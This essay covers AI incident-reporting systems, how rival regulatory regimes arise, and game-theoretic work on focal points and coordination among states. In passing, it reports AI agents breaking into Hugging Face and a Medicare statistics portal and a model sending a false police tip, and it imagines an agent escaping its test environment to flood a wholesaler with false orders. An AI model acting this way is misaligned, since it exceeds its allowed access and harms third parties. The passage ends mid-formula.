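# Shared incident reporting and rival regimes: how common reference points form in international technology governance

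## What are shared incident-reporting systems and rival regimes?

An incident-reporting system is a standing arrangement for people who know that a technology has failed to tell someone who can use the information. Pilots and reactor operators have worked with such systems for decades, while developers of artificial intelligence are only now coming under them. An *incident* is an event in which the technology caused harm, or one that met a reporting threshold set by a law or technical standard. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The system is shared when otherwise independent organisations or states all report to it, or link their own systems so that reports pass between them.

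Every such system operates within a *regime*, which is the set of rules, definitions, authorities and procedures that govern a subject in one jurisdiction or group of states. Regimes can differ considerably without causing harm. They become *rival regimes* when they cover the same subject, compete for adherents and cannot use each other's outputs. A country that joins one then gains access to its safety information but largely loses access to the other's.

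### What a report contains and where it goes

Most report forms cover the same basic topics. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI templates of the European Commission, the OECD (an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries) and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. All three cover when the event happened, which system was involved, what caused it and whom it hurt. But the templates agree less than this overlap suggests. The Commission's template has separate fields for start date, end date and date of detection but does not formally define them, so one company could enter the day it fixed the software as the end date, while another could enter the day the harm stopped. To identify the system, the Commission asks for serial numbers and software versions, while the OECD puts more weight on how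 autonomous the system was and in what setting people used it.

Finance has a more settled reporting format. In April 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE). According to a summary by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2026), FIRE has 87 information items, 39 of them optional. They fall into four parts: who is reporting to whom, what happened, how severe the impact was, and how the incident was resolved, including root causes and lessons.

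Incident reporting begins with detection. Automated monitors detect many incidents, but Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of them. The company then files a report, often in stages, with a short notice first and the causes later. The recipient classifies the incident under a *taxonomy*, the agreed set of categories for incidents. Analysts reconstruct what went wrong in the single case and look for patterns across many. The last step is to warn others who could suffer the same failure.

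Delay can occur anywhere on this path, and a filing deadline covers only part of it. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company detected this in late September and told the department in early October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Most of the delay came before detection, so a deadline that runs from discovery would have changed little.

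### Kinds of reporting system

People use "incident reporting" for several institutions that have little in common beyond the form.

Anyone can read the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI incidents monitor, which both collect cases largely from the news. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that such databases are limited to what somebody has published or volunteered, whereas the developer has the logs.

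A duty to report to an authority gets more information out of a company, because the company can be punished for staying silent. The duty usually covers only severe harm. There is some evidence that it changes behaviour. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a study of American laws that made firms report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because the prospect of reporting deterred unsafe practices.

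A confidential learning system, by contrast, protects reporters so that they will describe mistakes nobody else would have noticed. The best known is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA does not regulate airlines, and it removes identities from the reports. With certain exceptions, the FAA cannot use the reports for enforcement. Such systems matter most for near misses, which are far more common than disasters. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm.

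An emergency notification channel exists to get a report quickly to someone who can act on it, even if the report is incomplete. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is close to this type. It is a single point of contact that takes reports of ecological damage, railroad accidents and suspicious maritime activity and routes each to the responsible agency.

An *incident exchange* is a body or system through which separate organisations or states pass reports to one another. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs one for nuclear power plants. Wei and Heim use "reporting" for information that goes from one party to another above it, "disclosure" for information that goes from one party to many, and "sharing" for information that goes in several directions among parties who are not in a hierarchy. An exchange between states is a form of sharing, even when domestic law first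 required every report in it. Exchanges are hard to build largely because there is usually no one above the members who can make them contribute.

### Wei and Heim's comparison

Wei and Heim began with 22 candidate industries and kept nine with well-documented reporting systems: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They used the literature on these industries to identify seven dimensions on which anyone designing a reporting system has to make a choice.

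| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or accountability for harm |
| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments at several levels |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| Level of risk materialisation | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss or harm event |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
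| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| Action after the report | Sharing with trusted parties, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action |

(They count near misses as incidents. Many reporting duties do not, which is a reason to keep the two words apart.)

A reporting system's goal constrains most of its other design choices. People will not submit voluntary reports meant for learning if those reports go to the agency that issues fines. Systems that pursue both learning and enforcement are therefore rare, and Wei and Heim suggest building separate ones. Aviation did so, and the FAA alone maintains at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of employees.

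The comparison has limits as a frame for international questions. The cases centre on the United States and do not include finance, and Wei and Heim leave out emergency-response systems because these need a very different design. Their full classification covers systems from only seven of the nine industries, since reporting in healthcare and workplace safety was too decentralised to classify. It includes four systems that run between governments, three at the IAEA and one at the International Civil Aviation Organization. All four aim at learning, and none leads to regulatory action. Four systems from two industries are limited evidence, but they fit the suspicion that states will agree to learn from each other's accidents well before they accept international accountability for them.

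### Four layers of interoperability

*Interoperability* is the ability of separate regimes to read, use and rely on each other's reports without redoing the work. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) divides it into a technical half, the connection between systems, and a regulatory half, the intentional overlap and consistency between rules. That division is too coarse for incident reports because each half contains two things that can exist without each other, so it helps to think of four layers.

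**Legal definitions and thresholds** determine whether an incident must be reported, and better file formats cannot change that. When OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, California officials said the event fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold, while OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. It is unclear whether EU law required the notice.

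**Data format and taxonomy** determine whether the recipient can read the report and count it with others. Researchers disagree about how much uniformity this takes. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) urges policymakers to standardise taxonomies so that data from different countries are compatible. Sidhu and colleagues say that clashing definitions cause friction because they fix legal obligations, but that several taxonomies can coexist, with one sorting incidents by cause and another by harm. Both positions can hold. A database can label each record under several taxonomies, but its totals can be added to another database's only if the two share at least one set of labels.

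**The channel and its recipient** are the most mundane layer, but they are easy to get wrong. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. Any official could have understood the message, but OpenAI sent it too late and to the wrong place.

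**Willingness to rely on another's report** ultimately determines whether sharing saves work. An authority may fully understand a foreign finding and still order its own investigation, for legal reasons or out of distrust. The nearest evidence for AI comes from certification. *Closing the Gaps in AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes certification frameworks that lack mutual recognition agreements and have no official crosswalk from one jurisdiction's requirements to another's.

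In a hypothetical case, a company in country A is testing a software agent when the agent escapes its test environment and floods a medicine wholesaler in country B with false orders. The wholesaler's system freezes for six hours, but nobody is hurt. A's law requires a report of any such escape. B's law covers only death, injury and lasting damage, so the event is not an incident there. The two countries use the same form and categories, and A's agency sends the file to a staffed desk at B's agency within the hour. The desk officer can read it easily, but B's rules accept a root-cause analysis only from a laboratory that B has accredited, and the officer cannot order a new analysis because the event is below B's threshold. Anyone who inspected only the databases would conclude that the two regimes were well connected, because they share a format and a channel, but they differ on what counts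 as an incident and on whose analysis can be relied on.

### What incompatible regimes cost

Duplicate filing is the burden that firms complain about, and the easiest to count. Wei and Heim note that 22 US federal agencies had at least 45 cybersecurity incident-reporting requirements between them. *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023), an alert from the law firm Wiley, gives a total of 52, including proposed rules, with deadlines ranging from one hour to 60 days. Some agencies took reports by web form, others by secure file transfer or email. Three years later, the overlap had not obviously shrunk. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, identified 117 cybersecurity regulations and found that 80 had the same kind of reporting requirement as another, according to MLex's *US GAO says multiple sectors subject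 to potentially duplicative cybersecurity rules* (2026). That figure measures potential overlap rather than hours wasted. Congress could have harmonised these American requirements, but there is no equivalent legislature to harmonise requirements between countries.

Differing reporting requirements also cause problems for the authorities. The FSB observed in 2021 that when a bank reports one cyber incident under several sets of requirements, its supervisors receive differing information about the same event. This makes patterns hard to see. If the same fault appears once in each of five countries, and each files it under a different heading, each authority will see an isolated case rather than a trend.

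Incompatible rules and gaps between laws also let firms choose what they report. A candid report is useful to engineers, but Hoefer notes that it is just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor who wants to show what the company knew and when. Some American states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification rules, and companies there did not report breaches even when the encryption key was also compromised. Wei and Heim report that consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

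Finally, a warning that stays with one regulator harms people outside the transaction, because it doesn't reach a developer elsewhere who is about to make the same mistake. This can happen even within a single regime. GovAI points out that EU rules do not require developers to routinely share the lessons of an incident across the industry.

A single system is not always better than several. A study of aircraft collisions with wildlife estimated that 91% of them were reported to the FAA's reporting systems. Most of the reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed, some with details the central one lacked. Having several systems helped because the reports ended up in one place. Problems arise when systems cannot use each other's records, regardless of how many systems there are.

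### The claim under test

The hope that shared reporting will prevent rival regimes depends on three steps. First, states and firms join a shared system. Second, the system becomes the *default reference*, the institution, list or vocabulary that others cite and build on without having to justify the choice. Third, that status discourages incompatible rules, because a government that writes its own definitions makes its firms file twice and cuts its officials off from everyone else's records.

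Each link can fail while the others work. The obvious obstacle is getting organizations to join. When the US Federal Railroad Administration copied aviation's confidential system, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part. Incident sharing for AI is at an early stage. In October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary cross-border pilot that would begin with shared incident categories and secure reporting. Finland and Norway said expert talks would follow but gave no timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026).

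Members of a shared incident-reporting system can file reports as required and still use their own vocabulary for everything that matters to them, so membership alone does not make the system the default. Whether members converge depends on what each expects the others to do, which is the subject of focal point theory.

The link from a default format to compatible rules is the least certain. Authorities may adopt FIRE in part, rename its fields and decide which of them are essential, so two regulators can both use the format and still disagree about what a bank must report. A good common format might even make it easier for regulators to diverge.

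Similar rules may also be a cause of shared reporting rather than a result of it. The IAEA generally expects a country to have a national reporting system before it joins the international one, so new members have already built something similar to what existing members have. Finding shared reporting alongside similar rules therefore does not by itself show that the reporting made the rules similar.

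## How do focal points form when no one can impose a choice?

Governments that all want a common incident format, and do not much mind which, can still fail to get one because each has to guess which format the others will use. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) studied this kind of guessing in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He asked people to imagine having to meet someone in New York City on a known date, with no agreed place or hour and no way to contact each other. Most respondents chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

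Grand Central was a *focal point*, the option people choose because each expects the others to choose it. It had to be an obvious place to meet, though not necessarily a convenient one, for the particular people answering, who were in New Haven, Connecticut. In a 2005 interview with the Richmond Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, Schelling recalled that New England students in the 1950s mostly attended single-sex colleges and used to meet their dates in New York, where all their trains ran to Grand Central. Students now almost never give that answer.

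### Why payoffs cannot pick the answer

In a *coordination game* each party does best by matching the others' choice, and more than one match is possible. The game is *pure* when the parties care only about matching. In the simplest case two players each write "heads" or "tails", and both win a dollar if they write the same word. Each player does best to write the word they expect the other to write. Both matches are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning combinations of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

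Swapping the two words leaves the payoffs unchanged, so a rule based only on payoffs gives players no reason to prefer either one. Players following such a rule can do no better than choose at random, which produces a match half the time with two options and one time in ten with ten. Thinking harder doesn't help, because each player's best choice depends on a prediction of the other's choice, which depends on a prediction of the first player's, and so on without end.

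People trying to match each other's choices do much better than chance. In Schelling's informal sample, 36 people wrote heads and 6 wrote tails, so two random participants would have matched about 75% of the time. Two-fifths wrote 1 when asked for any positive number.

Schelling's respondents coordinated by using information that the payoffs leave out. Prominence helped, but Schelling found that uniqueness can matter more. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one. A prominent type of place may be useless for meeting if there are several of them, which suggests that founding another well-known international body may not help create a focal point.

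### Lewis on precedent

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis asked how a solution lasts once people have found it. One of his examples is a telephone call that drops. If both people dial, both get a busy signal, and if both wait, they stay disconnected. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes, and residents came to expect, without anyone decreeing it, that the original caller would ring back.

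On Lewis's account, a regularity in a group's behavior is a convention when everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform if the others do. These facts must also be *common knowledge*, meaning that each person knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. There must also be another regularity that would have worked if people had settled on it instead.

A default reference is close to a convention. It can persist without being the best option, because anyone who abandons it alone no longer matches what others use. Each successful use also gives people a reason to expect that others will use it again.

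Precedent, though, helps parties coordinate only if they agree on which past case a new situation resembles, since no two situations are identical. An AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers might look like a software flaw to a security engineer, a defective device to a medical regulator, and a transboundary accident to a diplomat. Each analogy leads to a different existing institution, so all three could follow precedent and still not choose the same one.

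### Picking, guessing and matching

Schelling's questions did not separate what first comes to a person's mind from what that person expects others to choose. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, separated the two with prompts such as "name any flower". Some people could answer however they liked, while others had to try to name the same flower as a partner. Answers matched much more often when people were trying to match, so they were doing more than naming their own favourites.

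Two main theories try to explain how players converge on a focal point. In *level-k* or cognitive hierarchy theories, some players pick whatever appeals to them, slightly more strategic players predict those picks and match them, and others respond to the slightly strategic players. In *team reasoning*, players look for a rule that would serve each of them best if they all followed it.

The theories can predict different choices. Nicholas Bardsley and three colleagues tested them in 2010 by asking participants, in separate tasks, to pick an item, guess what somebody else had picked, or try to match a partner's choice. If level-k theory is right, attempts to match should look much like guesses. *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points* (Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2024) describes two of the results. Dutch participants saw Mannheim listed with Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid.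 Only 17% guessed that somebody else had picked Mannheim, but 44% chose it when trying to match, apparently because it was the odd one out. English participants saw Calais listed with Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome, and favoured Paris for its fame, with 51% choosing it when guessing and 61% when trying to match. Both groups matched fairly well, but by different methods.

The test is imperfect. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, object that people's picks may reflect what they like rather than what is prominent, and that people trying to match each other may form different beliefs from people guessing what others picked. They still see evidence for both kinds of reasoning, which seems the fairest reading.

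Gneezy and Rottenstreich's own experiment bears more directly on institutions. They offered students in San Diego $5 for matching a partner on one of three names. When the names were James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce and Tianjin, 64% chose the Chinese city over the two American presidents. When the names were Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and Shanghai, only 38% chose the city, and matching was no better than chance. The students could still see which name was different, since 92% of a separate group chose Shanghai when paid to identify the odd one out. But when all the names were famous, hardly anyone seemed to think of using the difference to match.

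In a third version, with Lincoln, Washington and the less famous city of Tianjin, just 22% chose Tianjin. If officials reason at all similarly, they could pass over a specialised body with a unique function even if it were the best meeting point for incident reports. They would focus instead on two or three much more famous organisations, without being able to tell which of them the others will choose.

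### When the parties prefer different matches

So far, the players have not cared which option they match on. *Distributional conflict* arises when they prefer different options. In the simplest version, which Schelling tried, players A and B again choose heads or tails and win nothing unless they match. A gets $3 and B gets $2 if both choose heads, and the prizes are reversed if both choose tails.

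Both matches are still equilibria. There is also a third equilibrium, in which the players choose at random with particular odds. Let *q* be the probability that B chooses heads. A then expects 3*q* from heads and 2(1 − *q*) from tails, and is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which makes *q* 2/5. The same reasoning for B gives a probability of 3/5 that A chooses heads. The chance of a match is

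3/5 × 2/5 + 2/5 × 3/5 = 12/25, or 48%.

Each player expects 3 × 2/5, or $1.20. That is much less than the $2 either would get by giving way. It is also slightly less than the $1.25 each would expect if both tossed coins, because each player leans towards the option that suits them, and they prefer different options.

This equilibrium gets worse as the stakes in winning the argument rise. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* gives the probability that the players match as 2*a*/(1 + *a*)², where the better match is worth *a* to a player and the worse one is worth 1. When *a* is 10, that probability is about 17%.

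Schelling's respondents beat these odds. Heads was chosen by 16 of 22 A's and 15 of 22 B's, so 58% of random pairs would match. The B's knew that heads favoured the other side, but against those A's they would earn an average of $1.45 by choosing heads and only 82 cents by choosing tails. Schelling concluded that the disadvantaged party often accepts the focal option simply because the other side expects it to.

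Later experiments make that look optimistic. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, first asked people in Chicago to imagine meeting a partner at either the Sears Tower, then world-famous, or the little-known AT&T Building across the street. They then had players choose, for real money, between X and Y, with X the more prominent. The instructions, reproduced in the web appendix, stated that matching was in both players' interests. In the versions with unequal payoffs, the prominent option paid player 2 slightly more, and the other option reversed the payoffs. The final column below shows how often randomly paired players would match, calculated from the shares that chose each option.

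| Prominent option | Payoffs if both choose it (player 1, player 2) | Player 1s choosing it | Player 2s choosing it | Implied matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sears Tower | $100, $100 | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| Sears Tower | $100, $101 | 61% | 58% | 52% |
| Sears Tower | $100, $110 | 50% | 47% | 50% |
| X | $5, $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| X | $5, $5.10 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| X | $5, $6 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
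| X | $5, $10 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

A hypothetical difference of one dollar in a hundred was enough to remove most of the advantage of a world-famous landmark as a focal point. In the ten-cent game, most players chose the option that favoured their partner, apparently out of excessive politeness, and so failed to coordinate. With a dollar or more at stake, most chose the option that favoured themselves and also failed to coordinate.

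Level-k theory can account for the switch. If a player believes there is a 54% chance that the partner will choose the partner's own favourite, deferring in the ten-cent game is worth 0.54 × $5, or $2.70, while holding out is worth 0.46 × $5.10, or about $2.35. If the better prize rises to $6, holding out is worth $2.76, so the same belief now leads the player to hold out. Team reasoning has more trouble explaining these results, because a team would have ignored the ten cents and chosen X.

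Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that larger stakes improved matching on the prominent label when payoffs were equal, but made no difference when payoffs were unequal. This laboratory evidence gives little support to the argument that AI incidents are too important for governments to squabble over formats, at least when players cannot talk.

### Recommendations, and law as a recommendation

A third party can help both players in the $3 and $2 game without paying or threatening anyone. Suppose an adviser says "heads" where both players can hear. If B expects A to follow the advice, B gets $2 by following it too and nothing by ignoring it. When both follow it, A gets $3. If the adviser instead picks the option by tossing a coin in public, each player's expected payoff before the toss is $2.50, more than twice what the random equilibrium gives.

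Schelling gives the example of a department store with a sign that names the information booth as the meeting place for separated shoppers. The sign has no authority, but shoppers who see it know where to meet. In another of Schelling's games, a person who lost $16 and the person who found it each had to write down a claim, and both would lose everything if the claims added up to more than $16. A mediator suggested $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder, and told each of them that the other had heard the same suggestion. All 15 respondents wrote the mediator's figures. Knowing that the other had heard the suggestion probably mattered, since private advice would have left each party wondering what the other had been told.

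Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio (1992), in *Credible assignments in coordination games*, tested outside recommendations of this kind in the laboratory. In this literature, an assignment is credible if participants follow it. Chaudhuri, Zhou and colleagues (2006), in *Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game*, extended that work to a game with a safe equilibrium and a riskier one that pays everybody more. Most subjects reached the better outcome when someone recommended it, but not otherwise. This held even when the recommendation was only "almost" common knowledge, which suggests that people can coordinate without the infinite levels of knowing that others know that Lewis described.

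The legal scholar Richard McAdams has applied the same idea to law. He argues that a law changes behaviour partly through its penalties and people's respect for it, and partly by making one outcome the obvious one to expect. When a traffic light fails and a bystander starts waving cars through, drivers tend to obey, although the bystander cannot fine them, because nobody wants a collision and each driver can see that the others have seen the signal. International bodies mostly lack penalties, so this may be their main kind of influence. A published severity threshold could work the same way if governments mainly want to share a threshold.

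A recommendation will not work if participants would rather stay silent while others report. Each then gains by departing from the recommendation even when everyone else follows it, so the problem is no longer one of coordination. Seely, Van Huyck and Battalio (2005), in *Credible assignments can improve efficiency in laboratory public goods games*, tested nonbinding recommendations in a public goods game, where players are tempted to let others contribute. In groups of four, they found it difficult to make a recommendation of full contribution credible.

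Rival advisers can also prevent a focal point from forming. If a second sign in Schelling's store pointed to a different booth, the shoppers would again have to guess where to meet, this time by choosing which sign to believe. An organisation that hopes to make one option focal therefore needs either to be the obvious source of recommendations already or to get the other plausible sources to repeat its advice.

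### Starting small

Another way is to start with a few members and let the group grow. Roberto Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, tested this with a "weakest-link" game. Each player chooses an effort level from 1 to 7. A player earns 20 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest level anyone chose, minus 10 cents times the player's own level. Each player earns 90 cents if everyone chooses 7, and 30 cents if everyone chooses 1. Someone who chooses 7 while another player chooses 1 loses 30 cents.

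Everyone agrees which outcome is best here, so there is no distributional conflict. But one nervous player prevents the others from reaching it, and a larger group is more likely to contain one. In earlier experiments that Weber summarises, 86% of pairs had settled on 7, the best outcome, by the fifth round, while every group of eight or more had at least one player choosing 1.

Weber used 12 students in each session. In five sessions all 12 played from the start, and the lowest choice fell to 1 every time. In nine others, two students began alone and the rest joined gradually on a schedule that everyone knew, after watching the results of all the earlier rounds. When these groups reached 12 members, the lowest choice was still 7 in three of them, 5 in one, 3 in another and 1 in the other four. In three more sessions, newcomers had not seen the earlier rounds, and the lowest choice fell to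 1 in all three by the time they had eight members.

Growth therefore helped but was far from reliable. People in the same session influence each other, so each session is better counted as a single observation, and the difference between the grown groups and those that began large is then significant only at the 10% level. The pace of growth also seems to matter. In another experiment, four students acting as managers decided how fast to add members, and all four went too fast at first. Two started again more slowly and got 12 people coordinated at 6 and 7.

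The sessions where newcomers had not seen the history are perhaps the most relevant to an incident exchange. Candid reporting resembles choosing 7 because it benefits a member if the others are candid too and embarrasses that member if they aren't. A new member can learn what others expect by reading years of frank reports, but not just by signing the charter. The analogy is loose, though, because when one member is secretive, the exchange loses that member's reports but the others are still useful.

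Weber's result also does not solve the $3 and $2 problem. A small founding group can settle on a high standard of candour, or on definitions that suit the founders and leave latecomers to choose between the $2 match and no match. Nor does the experiment show how a large group could escape a poor outcome it has already settled on.

### From students to governments

Governments can talk to each other, unlike Schelling's parachutists and shoppers, but focal points can still help them coordinate. Talking would mostly make focal points unnecessary for two parties who want the same thing, but Weber notes that large groups in the laboratory struggle to coordinate even when they can communicate. Schelling also argued that focal points still matter in open negotiation. When each side would rather concede than lose the deal, and knows the same of the other, there is no logical place to stop, so negotiators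 settle at a point that stands out. Countries funding a postwar relief agency considered many different formulas and ended with a flat 1% of gross national product. The United States also preferred this formula, so it is hard to say how much the choice depended on the number being round.

Part of the skill in bargaining is shaping what will look obvious. Schelling asked people with incomes of $100 and $150 to divide a $25 tax bill without communicating. Most settled on $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most switched to an even split. Whoever prepares a committee's papers likewise influences the result before discussion begins, because a committee that starts from a table of incidents by number of deaths will find different thresholds natural than one that starts from a list of security breaches.

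Governments can also wait and watch one another, whereas players in the laboratory games chose at the same moment. If A can publicly commit to heads first, B must choose between $2 and nothing, and A gets the $3. That gives both sides a reason to publish early, but if both do, they may end up with two sets of rules that don't match. Holding back can also work. In one of Schelling's map games, only one player in each pair knew where the other was. Most of the uninformed players stayed put, and nearly all their informed partners walked the whole way to them.

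Finally, governments can leave, which may be less damaging than it sounds. *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017) studied a weakest-link game in which members could leave their groups, groups could merge, and larger groups could earn more. Most communities ended up with large, efficient groups, which started small and grew as doubters eventually joined.

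But that game, too, had one outcome that was best for everybody. The option to leave matters more in the $3 and $2 game. Suppose each side can run its own system alone for a value of $1.50. Either match is still better for both sides, but the random equilibrium gives each an expected value of only $1.20, so a cautious government may well stay out. If each expects the other to stay out, both are right to do so. Now suppose going alone is worth $2.20. Whichever side would get $2 from a match prefers to leave, so neither match is stable, although the two sides together would earn $5 by matching and only $4.40 apart. A payment of 50 cents from the side getting $3 to the side getting $2 would make matching better for both, but a focal point cannot provide that payment.

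## When do states agree on one institution, and when do they build rivals?

Choosing a common incident form is a coordination game. Getting governments to fill it in honestly is a different problem, because a government may prefer to read others' reports while leaving out its own worst incidents. Political scientists have argued since the early 1980s about how far these two problems explain the institutions that states build, and about whose preferences prevail in building them.

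### Coordination and collaboration

In *Coordination and collaboration*, Stein (1982) separated the two problems. States need *collaboration* when each does better by cheating whatever the others do, but all would be better off if nobody cheated, a situation known as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a frank report embarrasses the government that files it, lowering its payoff by 2, and raises the other government's payoff by 3. If both are frank, each gets 1, and if both stay silent, each gets 0. If only one is frank, it gets −2 and the silent one gets 3. Each government therefore does better by staying silent, whatever the other does.

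An agreement of this kind needs a definition of cheating and a way to detect it. Stein's book *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990), which reprints the article almost unchanged, gives the US–Soviet arms limitation agreements and the International Coffee Agreement as examples. Both had extensive systems for monitoring compliance.

*Coordination* takes much less policing. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, every flight control centre must have enough English speakers on duty to direct pilots who don't speak the local language. A Mexican pilot can still speak Spanish to a controller in Madrid. The rule needs little enforcement because a pilot who refused to use the only shared language would be among the first to suffer.

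Stein points out that when states break coordination agreements, they do so openly. A government that abandons a common standard wants the others to notice because it hopes to pull them towards a different one, whereas a government that is cheating tries to hide it. This difference offers a rough way to diagnose problems in an incident exchange. Missing reports suggest cheating, while a government that publishes its own taxonomy and offers to train its neighbours to use it is bargaining over the standard.

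Even a self-enforcing rule can favour one side. Stein imagines two cars meeting at a crossroads, where both drivers want above all to avoid a crash but neither wants to wait. One rule lets Cadillacs go ahead of Volkswagens, which would be "coordination for the powerful". Another gives priority to the car on the right, so each driver sometimes goes first. An exchange could likewise apply the largest market's definitions to every incident, or apply those of whichever country suffered the harm.

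Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, also objected to treating the prisoner's dilemma as the model for all cooperation, because coordination games have different implications for how stable an institution will be, how well it adapts and what a dominant state contributes. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepts that the two problems differ but denies that issues can be sorted into one or the other, because in almost any negotiation states must first bargain over which deal to adopt and then enforce it. Incident reporting fits this description well, because governments must agree on a threshold before anyone can hide an incident that crosses it.

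### Do ideas or power pick the bargain?

States that expect to deal with each other for years can sustain any of a very large number of agreements, because each can later punish the others for breaking the one they chose. This result, the folk theorem, helps explain how cooperation lasts, but not which agreement states will choose.

Geoffrey Garrett and Barry Weingast tried to fill that gap in *Ideas, Interests, and Institutions* (1993), an essay on the European Community's single market. Differing national product rules obstructed trade between members. Garrett's *International cooperation and institutional choice* (1992) counts over 20,000 standards in Germany and over 12,000 in Britain. Governments could have negotiated common replacements product by product, but that would have taken decades.

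In 1979 the European Court of Justice ruled that Germany could not bar cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur, for containing less alcohol than German law required of fruit liqueurs. The court reasoned that a product lawfully sold in one member state should normally be allowed into the others. Garrett and Weingast argue that this principle, *mutual recognition*, became a focal point among the many ways of opening the market. Governments could use it to judge who was keeping to the agreement in thousands of cases that no treaty could have listed, and the court could settle the unclear ones.

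*Judicial Politics in the European Community* (Alter and Meunier, 1994) denies that the ruling created a focal point around which governments agreed. The European Commission, the Community's executive, used the judgment to promote a new approach to harmonising rules, and interest groups then lobbied their governments for and against it. France and Germany, which had high standards to lose, were the strongest opponents of mutual recognition. If this is right, the court made one option prominent, but turning that option into policy took an organisation with staff and the power to propose laws, and a research institute that publishes an incident taxonomy has neither.

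Money also helped governments agree. Garrett describes the Community's regional funds, projected to reach $11 billion, or a quarter of its budget, by 1993, as a significant side-payment. Britain accepted the single market treaty more readily after France and Germany made concessions on the budget and farm policy. The governments that wanted the deal thus provided compensation, which a focal point cannot do.

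Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, argues that power shapes whether states form a regime and on what terms. The states in this study were already on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of deals where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, and they were fighting over which point on it to choose. Where some states were far stronger and there was no agreement on principles, no regime formed, and the stronger states broadcast radio programmes into other countries and photographed them from satellites as they pleased. States did create regimes for radio frequencies and telephone networks, where they needed each other's cooperation, but the terms changed as new technologies altered the members' bargaining power.

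Stein also discusses radio frequencies. Countries used to claim any free frequency and register it with an international board. This rule favoured whoever arrived first, but it looked neutral and was easy to accept while there was plenty of room. As the number of states grew and the band filled up, poorer countries demanded planned allocation instead. Stein treats the dispute as a coordination problem that had become a collaboration problem for some of the parties, while Krasner attributes it to distribution and power. Krasner's reading seems to explain more of the dispute, since the latecomers objected to their share and had little reason to complain about cheating.

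The two camps partly agree. Garrett and Weingast expect ideas to matter most when the candidate agreements divide the gains similarly and the parties are about equally powerful. This fits the laboratory evidence, in which even small differences in payoff took away most of a prominent option's pull. The camps still disagree about how often this is the case among states. The conditions probably hold for many parts of an incident form, such as the order of the fields, where any well-known template would serve. Krasner's account is the better guide to reporting thresholds, because a threshold determines whose companies have to report.

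### Why a lasting deal is harder to reach

Fearon shows that states can find it harder to agree on terms when they expect a long future together. Earlier theorists of cooperation had argued that this expectation makes states cooperate more readily, because the threat of later retaliation deters cheating.

In Fearon's model, two states prefer different deals, and both lose until they agree on one. In one of his numerical examples, a state gets 1 a year under its preferred deal and 0 under the other, and it loses 5 a year while there is no deal. Both states discount the future by 10% a year, so a permanent advantage of 1 a year is worth 10 today (1/0.10).

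A state that holds out therefore gives up 5 a year for a chance to gain 10. Holding out breaks even if the other side concedes at a rate of 5/10, or one half, per year. The same is true for both sides, so their combined rate of concession is 1 per year. The average wait is one year, and the probability of a deal within the first year is 1 − *e*^(−1), about 63%.

Now suppose the states care more about the future and discount it by only 5%. The prize is then worth 20, each side need concede at a rate of only one quarter per year to keep the other waiting, and the average wait doubles to two years. At a discount rate of 1% it is ten years. The general formula for the average wait is

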